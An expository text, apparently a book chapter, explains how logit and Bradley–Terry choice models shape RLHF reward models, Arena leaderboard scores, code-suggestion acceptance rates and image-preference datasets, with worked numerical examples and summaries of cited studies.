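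Suppose 60% of people like one kind of response and 40% like another, and nobody cares which response of their favourite kind they get. If the menu contains two responses of the majority's kind and one of the minority's, the majority splits evenly between its two, and the shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A reward model based on the logit rule can match these shares exactly only by scoring the minority's response ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.29 higher than each of the majority's. With one response of each kind, the shares would be 0.6 and 0.4, and the majority's response would score 0.41 higher.

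The error depends on how often each kind of response appears. If two kinds had equal scores, the logit rule would give each a share of choices equal to its share of places on the menu. A kind whose share of choices is smaller than its share of places therefore receives a lower score, even if most people prefer it. Xu and colleagues derive a formula that lets us calculate how much support a kind of response needs to get the higher score if the generator produces it 80% of the time.

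| Responses per menu | Support needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 10 | 78% |

A generator that already writes mostly what people like therefore makes the problem worse. Xu and colleagues simulated training with such a generator when 60% of people preferred one kind of response. The trained model learned to produce the kind the majority preferred almost always when each menu had two responses, but it learned to produce the kind the minority preferred when menus were larger.

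In one experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the question of whether the physicist Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 gave mostly short answers, and GPT-4 gave more informative ones. In place of human raters, the experiment used GPT-4, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one the other 70%. The simulated raters picked a GPT-4 answer in about 70% of cases, whether the menu had one answer from each model or three from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5.

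The researchers trained one reward model on 800 menus of two answers and another on 800 menus of four, then tested both on 1,000 new pairs. The model trained on pairs predicted the choice correctly about 70% of the time, and the one trained on menus of four did so less than 50% of the time. Accuracy dropped because, when three GPT-4 answers share 70% of the choices, each gets about 23%, less than the 30% that goes to the one GPT-3.5 answer.

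The experiment shows what the fitting method does when choosers treat similar answers as interchangeable. It doesn't establish how often people do so, because the instructions to the simulated raters largely built that behaviour in, and the reported results cover one prompt. Pairwise comparisons don't reveal the problem because, as Pitis points out, any choice rule trivially satisfies IIA when there are only two options.

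Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could convert a choice from four into several pairwise comparisons. Counting the chosen answer as beating each of the others doesn't help here. In 100 menus, GPT-4 answers beat the short GPT-3.5 answer 70 times. The short answer is chosen only 30 times, but it beats three GPT-4 answers each time, for 90 wins, so it still appears better. Full rankings would work, because the 70 raters who want detail would place all three GPT-4 answers above the short one, giving 210 wins against 90.

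Some training methods fail even with pairs because they use the language model's own probability of a response in place of a separate score. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea with ten equivalent wordings, and 40% prefer another with 100. To match the votes, the model must make each wording of the popular idea 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the other. The popular idea then gets only 15/115, or 13%, of the total probability. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long responses, since a long message can be worded in more ways.

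### Raters who want different things

In a *mixed logit* model, each person follows a logit rule with their own utilities, so the population can violate IIA even though no individual does. In the example with two kinds of response, suppose each person's favourite kind has a utility advantage of 3 at λ = 1. The model then predicts shares of 31%, 31% and 38% on the menu of three, close to what Xu and colleagues assume, and 59% and 41% on a menu of two.

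Pairwise votes often can't reveal differences among raters. Suppose everyone in one population is indifferent between responses A, B and C. In another, half the people rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Both populations split evenly on every pair. If people choose from all three, each response gets a third of the choices in the indifferent population, but nobody in the divided one chooses B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) cites a general result that pairwise preferences cannot identify the different types of rater and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

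In this example, linking each person's votes would also work, because everyone in the divided population who picks A over B also picks B over C. Developers can link votes only if they record who made each comparison. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) surveyed its 1,500 participants about their backgrounds and preferences, and focused on value-laden prompts on which people disagree.

When a developer ignores these differences and fits one score per response, the scores rank responses by their average win rate against the others, provided that raters compare all pairs equally often. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Voting theorists call this ranking rule the *Borda count*. The result holds because the best-fitting model predicts exactly as many wins for each response as it actually received, just as it predicted seven votes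 out of ten for A. Predicted wins rise with a response's score, so a response with more wins must have a higher score.

Win rates don't measure how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose the information lowers utility by 0.1 for 80% of students, because it wastes their time, and raises it by 1 for the other 20%. Mentioning the grant then raises average utility by 0.12. But if all students vote for the response they prefer, 80% vote against mentioning it, and the reward model learns to favour responses that leave it out.

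Noise can correct this. If students follow the logit rule at λ = 1, the majority's votes split almost evenly because its preference is slight, and 53% of all votes favour mentioning the grant. At λ = 10, only 42% do, and the reward model again learns to omit it. More careful raters can make the scores a worse guide to average utility, because noisy votes reflect how strong preferences are.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad the outcome can be. They assume that each user follows the Bradley–Terry model with utilities between 0 and 1. They define *distortion* as the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility of what the training method selects, in the worst case. If each user makes only one comparison, then with many possible responses and even with unlimited users, no method can guarantee a distortion below

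(λ/2) × (1 + exp(−λ)) / (1 − exp(−λ))

For standard RLHF with no limit on how far training can move the model, they prove that the distortion is at most the square of this number.

| λ | Best possible guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

An example at λ = 4 explains the middle row. Suppose 17% of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining 83% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority votes for A almost every time, and the majority votes against it 60% of the time, so A wins half of its comparisons. Votes between any two of the other responses are also split evenly. No method can distinguish A from the other responses using these votes, although A's average utility is 0.17 and the others' is 0.083.

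In practice, developers penalise the model for moving far from its original distribution. Gölz and colleagues show that, with this penalty, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with λ when raters mostly compare responses with one that the trained model can hardly ever produce. The scores fit those common comparisons well but can put the remaining responses in the wrong order. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether the problem is as severe when the compared responses come from the model's own distribution.

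They also analyse *Nash learning from human feedback*, which looks for a distribution over responses that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other distribution within the same limit. It has the best possible guarantee in the table, with or without the limit. All these figures are for worst cases, and typical losses could be much smaller.

### A misjudged λ

Developers who assume a precision of λ = 1 when the raters' true value is 0.5 will infer utility gaps half as large as the true ones, but they will still rank the responses in the right order. The ranking also stays correct if raters share the same utilities but differ in precision, because they still choose the better response more often.

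The size of the gaps matters when developers balance the score against a KL penalty. Suppose half of a model's letters are good, a good letter is worth 1 more than a bad one, and the penalty has a weight of 0.25. With raters at λ = 1, training raises the share of good letters to 98%. With raters at λ = 0.5, it raises the share to only 88%. A developer who notices the difference can compensate by lowering the penalty's weight.

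If precision varies from pair to pair, a fitted reward model can even rank responses in the wrong order. Suppose response A is worth 1, B is worth 0.8 and C is worth 0. A is long and hard to judge, so raters compare it with the others at λ = 1, but they compare B with C at λ = 4. They choose A over B 55% of the time, A over C 73% of the time and B over C 96% of the time. A wins every majority vote, but B has the higher average win rate, at 71% against 64%. If all pairs are equally common, the fitted reward model scores B higher than A and predicts that 55% of raters will choose B over A, when only 45% do.

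Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if such errors are independent and have the same distribution for every response, the scores rank responses by average utility under mild conditions, whether the errors are Gumbel, normal or uniform. Without that restriction, the ranking can be wrong even when a majority always chooses the response with the higher average utility, as in the example with A, B and C. No algorithm that uses only anonymous comparisons can avoid this in every case. The exact shape of the error distribution therefore matters much less than whether some responses are harder to judge than others.

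Defenders of Bradley–Terry can answer that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) calls the model a "smooth surrogate" for preferences that are noisy and partly cyclic. Its developers look for contradictory comparisons and correct them or reduce their weight before training. Chatbot Arena votes partly support this defence. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), Bakshi, Bose and colleagues found that correcting for near-copies changed the predicted odds between related models but hardly changed their ranking.

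The defence works for a program that generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. It is weaker for training with a KL penalty, which uses the gaps between scores, because those gaps can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues tested a large Bradley–Terry reward model on MultiPref. The response it scored higher had an average predicted win probability of 0.84 on pairs where raters agreed on a favourite, and still 0.76 on pairs that most raters called a tie. The four-response experiment shows that a wrong choice rule can also reverse the order of the scores.

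### What the alternatives gain

Several newer methods give each response a distribution of scores instead of a single number, so that a wide distribution can signal disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained such a model on all the individual ratings rather than on majority votes. It distinguished diverging pairs from pairs on which raters agreed with an AUROC 0.16 higher than that of standard reward models. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random diverging pair as more divisive than a random agreed one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

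Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a similar method on human comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They then gave the reward models pairs of responses to *jailbreak* prompts, which are designed to trick a language model into giving harmful answers. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful response higher, and how often it matched human judgements of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

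| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Matched helpfulness judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley–Terry | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, judged by its average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, judged by its low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring each response at the lowest 1% of its distribution, so that a response some raters would strongly reject scored badly. Using the distribution without this cautious scoring didn't help. A standard model trained only on harmlessness judgements scored the harmful response higher just 3.7% of the time, but its accuracy on helpfulness was no better than guessing.

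Other alternatives can represent cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes each response by several numbers instead of one, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) combines an ordinary score with a cyclic part. In the 2026 paper's experiments, the combined model learned faster and was more accurate than the multi-number model. But in both papers the researchers constructed the cycles themselves, for instance by ranking one pair of responses on honesty and the next on helpfulness. The results show that these models can learn cycles if they exist, but not whether they would predict raters' choices better.

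Bakshi and colleagues tested a smaller change on human votes, adding four to six parameters to the Bradley–Terry model to account for ties and for similarity between related AI models. On votes held back from fitting, the plain Bradley–Terry model put the odds between related AI models about 9% too close to even, and the correction roughly halved this error. The corrected model also predicted the votes better overall, but mostly because it accounted for ties. When they applied the correction to newly released AI models without refitting it, the improvement in the odds was too small for their test to confirm.

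## Choices recorded in deployed systems

People who use an AI product choose outputs for their own purposes, and the product's logs record many of those choices. These logs are far larger than experimental datasets. But the product determines which options each person sees, and the logs rarely show what the person read.

### How Arena turns votes into scores

The largest public record of such choices comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors compare two models' answers and can pick the better one, call a tie or vote that "both are bad". On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, anyone may take part, the models' names appear only after the vote, and votes cast after the names appear don't count.

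Arena randomly picks the two models a visitor compares. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes public models as having roughly equal chances of being picked, with extra appearances for new and leading ones. Visitors write their own prompts and decide whether to vote, so only the selection of models is random.

Arena's score is a Bradley–Terry utility on a different scale. Each model has one utility, and the calculation fits these to the votes as in training a reward model, giving less weight to votes on pairs that appear often. It then multiplies the utilities by 400/ln 10, or about 174, and adds a constant that fixes the score of one reference model. On this scale a 400-point gap means odds of about 10 to 1, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes, so

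P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400))

In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points and Claude Opus 5.5 ranked fifth with 1,507. The 20-point gap gives Gemini an expected 1/(1 + 10^(−20/400)) = 52.9% of votes between the two, which at λ = 1 corresponds to a utility gap of only 0.12. Granite 4.1 8B, a much smaller model, had 1,305 points, and its expected share of votes against Gemini was still 22%.

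Arena lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes. Even if its opponents are equally strong and we know their scores exactly, 1,000 votes leave a 95% margin of error of about 21 points either way, slightly more than the gap between first and fifth place. Arena therefore reports a rank spread next to each rank, showing the best and worst positions that the confidence intervals allow.

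### Ties and "both are bad"

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed three Arena datasets in which ties made up 30–40% of the votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual Arena calculation, which counts a win as two wins and a tie as one win and one loss. If model A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, loses 20 and ties 20, it gets credit for 70% of the votes and leads by 147 points. Without the ties, A would have 75% and a lead of 191 points.

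Tang and colleagues doubt that a tie means two models are equally good. They replayed the votes in order, updating the models' scores after each one, and found that skipping the updates for ties improved predictions of later outcomes, including ties, by 1–3% in relative terms. In a sample of 3,000 votes, ties were 37% more likely for very easy prompts and 35% more likely for highly objective ones, while the gap between the two models' scores had little effect on the likelihood of a tie.

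The weak link between score gaps and ties is roughly what the Rao–Kupper model predicts, even though the model attributes ties to small differences in utility. If equally good AI models tie 31% of the time, the model predicts that AI models 100 points apart still tie 29% of the time. The evidence that easy questions produce ties is more of a problem, because the standard calculation ignores the question.

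In the same replay, Bradley–Terry scores predicted the winner in 61–70% of votes that had one. Even perfectly estimated scores would fall short of 100%. If one model has a 65% chance of beating another in each vote, someone who knows only the models' names can expect to predict at most 65% of the results.

The "both are bad" button lets visitors reject both options. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models that never changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

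The rise remained after Chen and colleagues controlled for features of the prompts, and it also appeared among returning voters. The researchers identified voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people. People may have come to expect more or learned to spot more flaws. Either change would make them harder to please, so the votes are not enough to distinguish the two.

These results are hard to reconcile with a logit model in which rejecting both answers has a fixed utility. An average model on the platform in August 2024 had an expected score of about 78% against an average one from May 2023. Ignoring ties, an improvement that large should have cut "both are bad" votes from 19.4% to about 6%, but they ended at 20.6%. Harder prompts may explain some of this, but a developer who treats the value of "none of these" as constant will probably overestimate how often people accept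 better drafts.

### Order, length and formatting

Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that visitors favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry calculation. Visitors could skip these comparisons, but Arena doesn't use the skips, so the resulting scores describe only people who made a choice.

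Suppose appearing on the left adds 0.2 to an answer's log-odds of being chosen. Two equally good models would then split the votes 55% to 45%, and a model that always appeared on the left would gain about 35 Elo points. Switching models between sides lets an analyst separate the effect of position from the models' utilities.

Earlier choices also shape later menus. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers about 140,000 votes from 2025, explains that a visitor who asks a follow-up question gets two new models, and both receive the answer that won the previous round. About 70% of votes were the first in their session. Google's Gemini models did worse in later rounds, but less so when the previous winning answer had also come from a Gemini model. A single score per model averages over these situations.

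Visitors may also reward long or neatly formatted answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) estimates this effect by adding differences in length, headings, bold text and lists to the regression. It divides each difference by the two answers' total, so a 20-word gap counts for much more between answers of 40 and 20 words than between answers of 520 and 500. The coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. An answer that is longer by one unit on the normalised scale therefore wins 56% of votes against an equally good one, which is equivalent to a 43-point advantage.

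With these controls, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, warned that the analysis is observational. If a longer answer is better because it explains its reasoning, the controls remove some of the model's real quality along with the effect of its style. The effects of style also differ between uses, and in August 2025 Arena left the controls out of its default ranking for search tools while it studied them.

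### How firm the ranking is

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes someone would have to delete to change the top model. For Chatbot Arena, the answer was two. Both were defeats of GPT-4-1106-preview by models ranked 43rd and 45th, and without them it moved from second to first. Other datasets needed more deletions:

| Dataset | Votes | Deletions that change first place |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) |
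| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 (2.74%) |

Upsets matter most because more surprising votes have larger effects. If a model has a 90% chance of winning and loses, that vote lowers its score nine times as much as a win would have raised it. But for a model with 4,000 votes, mostly against somewhat weaker opponents, deleting two such losses adds only about 0.4 points, so the top two models in the dataset must have been almost exactly level. The result is a good reason to ignore a lead of a fraction of a point, but it doesn't show that large gaps are fragile. Huang and colleagues searched for the most damaging votes, and deleting two at random would almost never matter.

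MT-bench, the most robust dataset, used expert raters and 80 prepared questions. It also included only six models, so wider gaps between them could explain part of the difference.

A second concern is that the Bradley–Terry formula may be wrong. In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) train a flexible program to predict votes from the prompt and the pair of models. They then calculate a ranking score from those predictions and use the recorded votes to correct it. For example, if the program predicts that A beats B 60% of the time but A wins 65% of their actual votes, the correction raises the estimate. Each vote on a rarely compared pair counts for more.

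The ranking score can be a Bradley–Terry score, an average win rate or *rank centrality*. Rank centrality is based on an imaginary rater who keeps switching between models, moving more often to those that people prefer. A model's score is the long-run share of time the rater spends with it.

In simulations with 1,000 to 3,000 examples, the corrected method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores 85–97% of the time, compared with 5–20% without the correction. A method that assumed Bradley–Terry was more accurate than the flexible method when the simulated votes followed that model, and less accurate otherwise. On 32,980 Arena prompts and 20 models, all the rankings were largely consistent with the original one. Frauen and colleagues did not test whether their method predicts new votes better, so the practical gain on Arena remains unclear.

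Votes between similar models are also more lopsided than Bradley–Terry predicts. Bakshi and colleagues found that, between versions of one model, the log-odds of the stronger one winning were 1.37 times the predicted value. The factor was 1.26 for different sizes of the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. Llama 3 70B, for example, won 64.7% of its untied votes against the smaller Llama 3 model, although their results against other models implied 60.3%. Related models also tied more often. A nested logit with τ ≈ 0.73 reproduces the factor of 1.37. Inattention alone doesn't explain the pattern, because skimming would make similar answers harder to tell apart and the votes less lopsided.

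### What the votes measure

*Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that such votes reward answers that seem helpful and do little to enforce accuracy, honesty or safety. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that the votes measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions. That seems fair when visitors ask about something they can't check, but less convincing when they run the code they asked for, and about a third of Arena's text votes fall under software and IT services. In both cases, the utility in the formula represents what visitors preferred after any checking they did.

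Some visitors put little effort into voting. *RSI Arena* (2026), which describes a small site of the same kind, counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers. This and other checks left 1,291 of 1,685 votes. Arena also filters votes, removing duplicated prompts, questions that try to reveal a model's name, and users with anomalous voting patterns.

Critics also object that companies can test many unreleased versions of a model and publish the best score. Even if the versions are equally good, the highest score will be too high because of luck. If each version gets 3,000 votes, its score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest of 50 would be about 14 points too high on average. Arena puts the effect at about 11 points and says it fades as new votes arrive. However, new votes can't remove an advantage gained by tuning a model to what Arena's visitors like.

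### Accepting code suggestions

Coding assistants show a programmer one suggestion at a time, usually in grey text after the cursor. The programmer accepts it with a keystroke or carries on typing, so they can always decline without effort. In most products' ordinary logs, nothing about the suggestions has been randomised, and the participants are whoever uses the tool at work.

Reported acceptance rates for AI code suggestions mostly lie between 20% and 40%. *CodeCompose* (Murali, Maddila and colleagues, 2023) reports that programmers at Meta accepted 22% of suggestions from an internal tool. *Sea Change in Software Development* (Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards, 2023) gives a rate of almost 30% for GitHub Copilot, and *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) gives 37% for Google. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan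 and colleagues, 2025) reports that programmers accepted 33% of suggestions but only 20% of suggested lines. The suggestions they accepted must therefore have been about half as long, on average, as those they rejected, which fits the idea that people reject suggestions that are hard to check.

These rates depend on when each product makes suggestions as well as how good the suggestions are, so a higher rate doesn't show that a product's suggestions are better. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), the coding company Cursor describes an update that made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If programmers typed as much as before, they accepted almost the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the rate rose because the tool made fewer of them.

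Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) treat this as a decision problem in *When to Show a Suggestion?* Reading a suggestion takes time, and accepting a good one saves time. In a simple version of their model, the assistant should show a suggestion if

P(accept) × time saved by accepting > time spent reading

If reading a suggestion takes 3 seconds and an accepted one saves 12, a coding assistant should show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Mozannar and colleagues estimate that chance in two stages. The first uses only the code so far and the programmer's recent behaviour, so it can avoid the delay of generating a suggestion that is likely to be rejected. The second also uses the suggestion itself. They tested the method on logs from 535 Copilot users and found that it could have hidden a substantial share of the suggestions that people rejected.

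The programmer's recent activity was important for these predictions. A programmer may welcome a suggestion while writing routine code but find the same suggestion a nuisance while thinking through a design, so a choice model that gives it one fixed utility leaves out part of what drives acceptance. Mozannar and colleagues also warn that an assistant that selects suggestions for their chance of acceptance can offer worse ones. Because they replayed old logs, they could not observe how programmers would have behaved if the assistant had shown fewer suggestions.

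*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) brought random menus to this setting with a free editor extension that showed volunteers two completions from different models, one above the other. The programmer could accept either or ignore both. The extension served over 4.5 million suggestions and collected over 11,000 choices, so the choices come from a tiny and probably unusual share of the menus.

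Programmers tended to take the upper completion, which they could accept with a quicker keystroke, so Chi and colleagues randomised the order to avoid favouring any model. A pair can't appear until the slower model has finished, so they also sampled fast pairs more often, which cut the median wait by about a third. Because both completions appear together, a slow model doesn't lose votes to its rival for being slow, but it does make the programmer more likely to move on before either appears. The record of choices doesn't include this effect.

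### Accepted code and kept code

Programmers may accept a suggestion only to take a closer look at it. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers label recordings of their own work with Copilot. The programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion before checking it, because accepted code is easier to read and test. The log still records an acceptance if the programmer then deletes half of the code.

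Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, also measured how much accepted code remained up to ten minutes later, but the acceptance rate better predicted how productive programmers felt. The acceptance rate is therefore a reasonable measure of whether people like the tool, but not of whether the code is good.

Coding agents present a larger unit of choice, a whole set of changes submitted as a *pull request*, which the project's maintainers can merge, send back for changes or close. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) covers over 456,000 such requests from five agents and reports that maintainers accepted them less often than those written by people. The gap may partly reflect differences in the tasks given to agents and people, which were not assigned at random.

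*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 pull requests made with Claude Code in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, and 54.9% of those needed no further changes, so about 46% of all the pull requests were merged as submitted. The rate is much higher than for suggestions in an editor, but the programmer who ran the agent had usually looked at the work before submitting it, so the maintainers were choosing among options that someone had already filtered.

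More recent records use signals other than approval. Arena's agent leaderboard, launched in June 2026, draws on file downloads, expressions of disapproval and repeated attempts. In September 2026, Arena changed its measure of how well agents follow corrections. The old version measured only what happened after a user corrected the agent, so an agent that made more mistakes had more chances to score. An acceptance rate has a similar weakness, because the product's behaviour determines which cases count.

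### Picking images

Pick-a-Pic is the best-known public record of choices among generated images. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a free website where people wrote a prompt, saw two images and picked one or said they had no preference. A new image then replaced the rejected one, and the process continued until the person changed the prompt. The dataset has more than 500,000 comparisons and 35,000 prompts. The site had no button for rejecting both images, although people could write another prompt.

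Kirstain and colleagues fitted a scoring program with a two-option logit rule, treating "no preference" as half a vote for each image. It predicted 70.5% of held-out comparisons correctly, compared with 68.0% for human experts. The experts had to guess, from the prompt alone, what a stranger wanted, so their accuracy isn't an upper limit. The winning image stays on the screen, so the next image is compared with one the person has already chosen. If people favour what they have already picked, the fitted utilities will partly reflect that habit.

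In *Human Preference Score*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) collected choices that users of an image generator had made on a public Discord server. The dataset has 98,807 images for 25,205 prompts, and 23,722 of the prompts came with four images. Wu and colleagues trained their scoring program to give the chosen image a high probability under the logit rule. Many images for the same prompt are probably near-copies, which the rule handles badly. The dataset also includes only menus from which someone chose, so it can't show how often users were disappointed by all four images.

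Votes on newer image sites work more like Arena's text votes. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes voters choosing between random pairs of images from hidden models, with ties allowed, and reports millions of votes on more than 50 models. Arena once let other members of its Discord server vote on video comparisons, but since March 2026 only the person who wrote the prompt can vote. That person knows what they wanted, so their choice is closer to how people choose in ordinary use.

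### What a log can't separate

Suppose an assistant always shows one code suggestion in the same place, and programmers accept 30%. At λ = 1, at least three accounts fit this figure exactly:

- *Low utility.* Programmers read every suggestion, have no habit either way and value accepting at −0.85 relative to typing on.
- *Inattention.* They look at only 40% of suggestions, but value accepting at 1.10, so they accept 75% of those they look at.
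- *Habit.* They read every suggestion and value accepting at 1, but their default is to keep typing 86% of the time.

A million more records of the same kind would only make the 30% estimate more precise. The next table shows what each account predicts if the assistant changes something.

| Change | Low utility | Inattention | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Every suggestion is worth 1 more | 54% | 36% | 54% |
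| Programmers look at every suggestion | 30% | 75% | 30% |
| Accepting and typing on become equally likely defaults | 30% | 30% | 73% |

Improving suggestions helps much less if people aren't looking at them, so it can test for inattention. But it can't distinguish low utility from habit, because a default has the same effect as extra utility in the KL rule. Only changing the default can separate those two. These explanations also require different remedies, since a developer who mistakes inattention for a poor model will spend money on improvements that most users never see.

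Ordinary logs contain some variation in how options are shown, but it usually isn't random. If an assistant puts the draft it rates highest at the top, and people pick the top draft 60% of the time, analysts can't tell from the log how much of that is due to quality and how much to position. A change in the ranking rule sometimes lets them separate the two. In August 2009, the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange began listing equally rated answers in random order instead of by age. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) found that an older answer was up to 30% more likely to be chosen when it came first than when the order was random. People wrote those answers, but the same comparison would work for AI drafts.

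Rather than wait for such an accident, a company could shuffle the order of drafts on a small share of menus, sometimes show one draft instead of three, and record which drafts people opened and whether they left without choosing. This would help the company find out why users choose what they do, but some users would see a worse order than usual.
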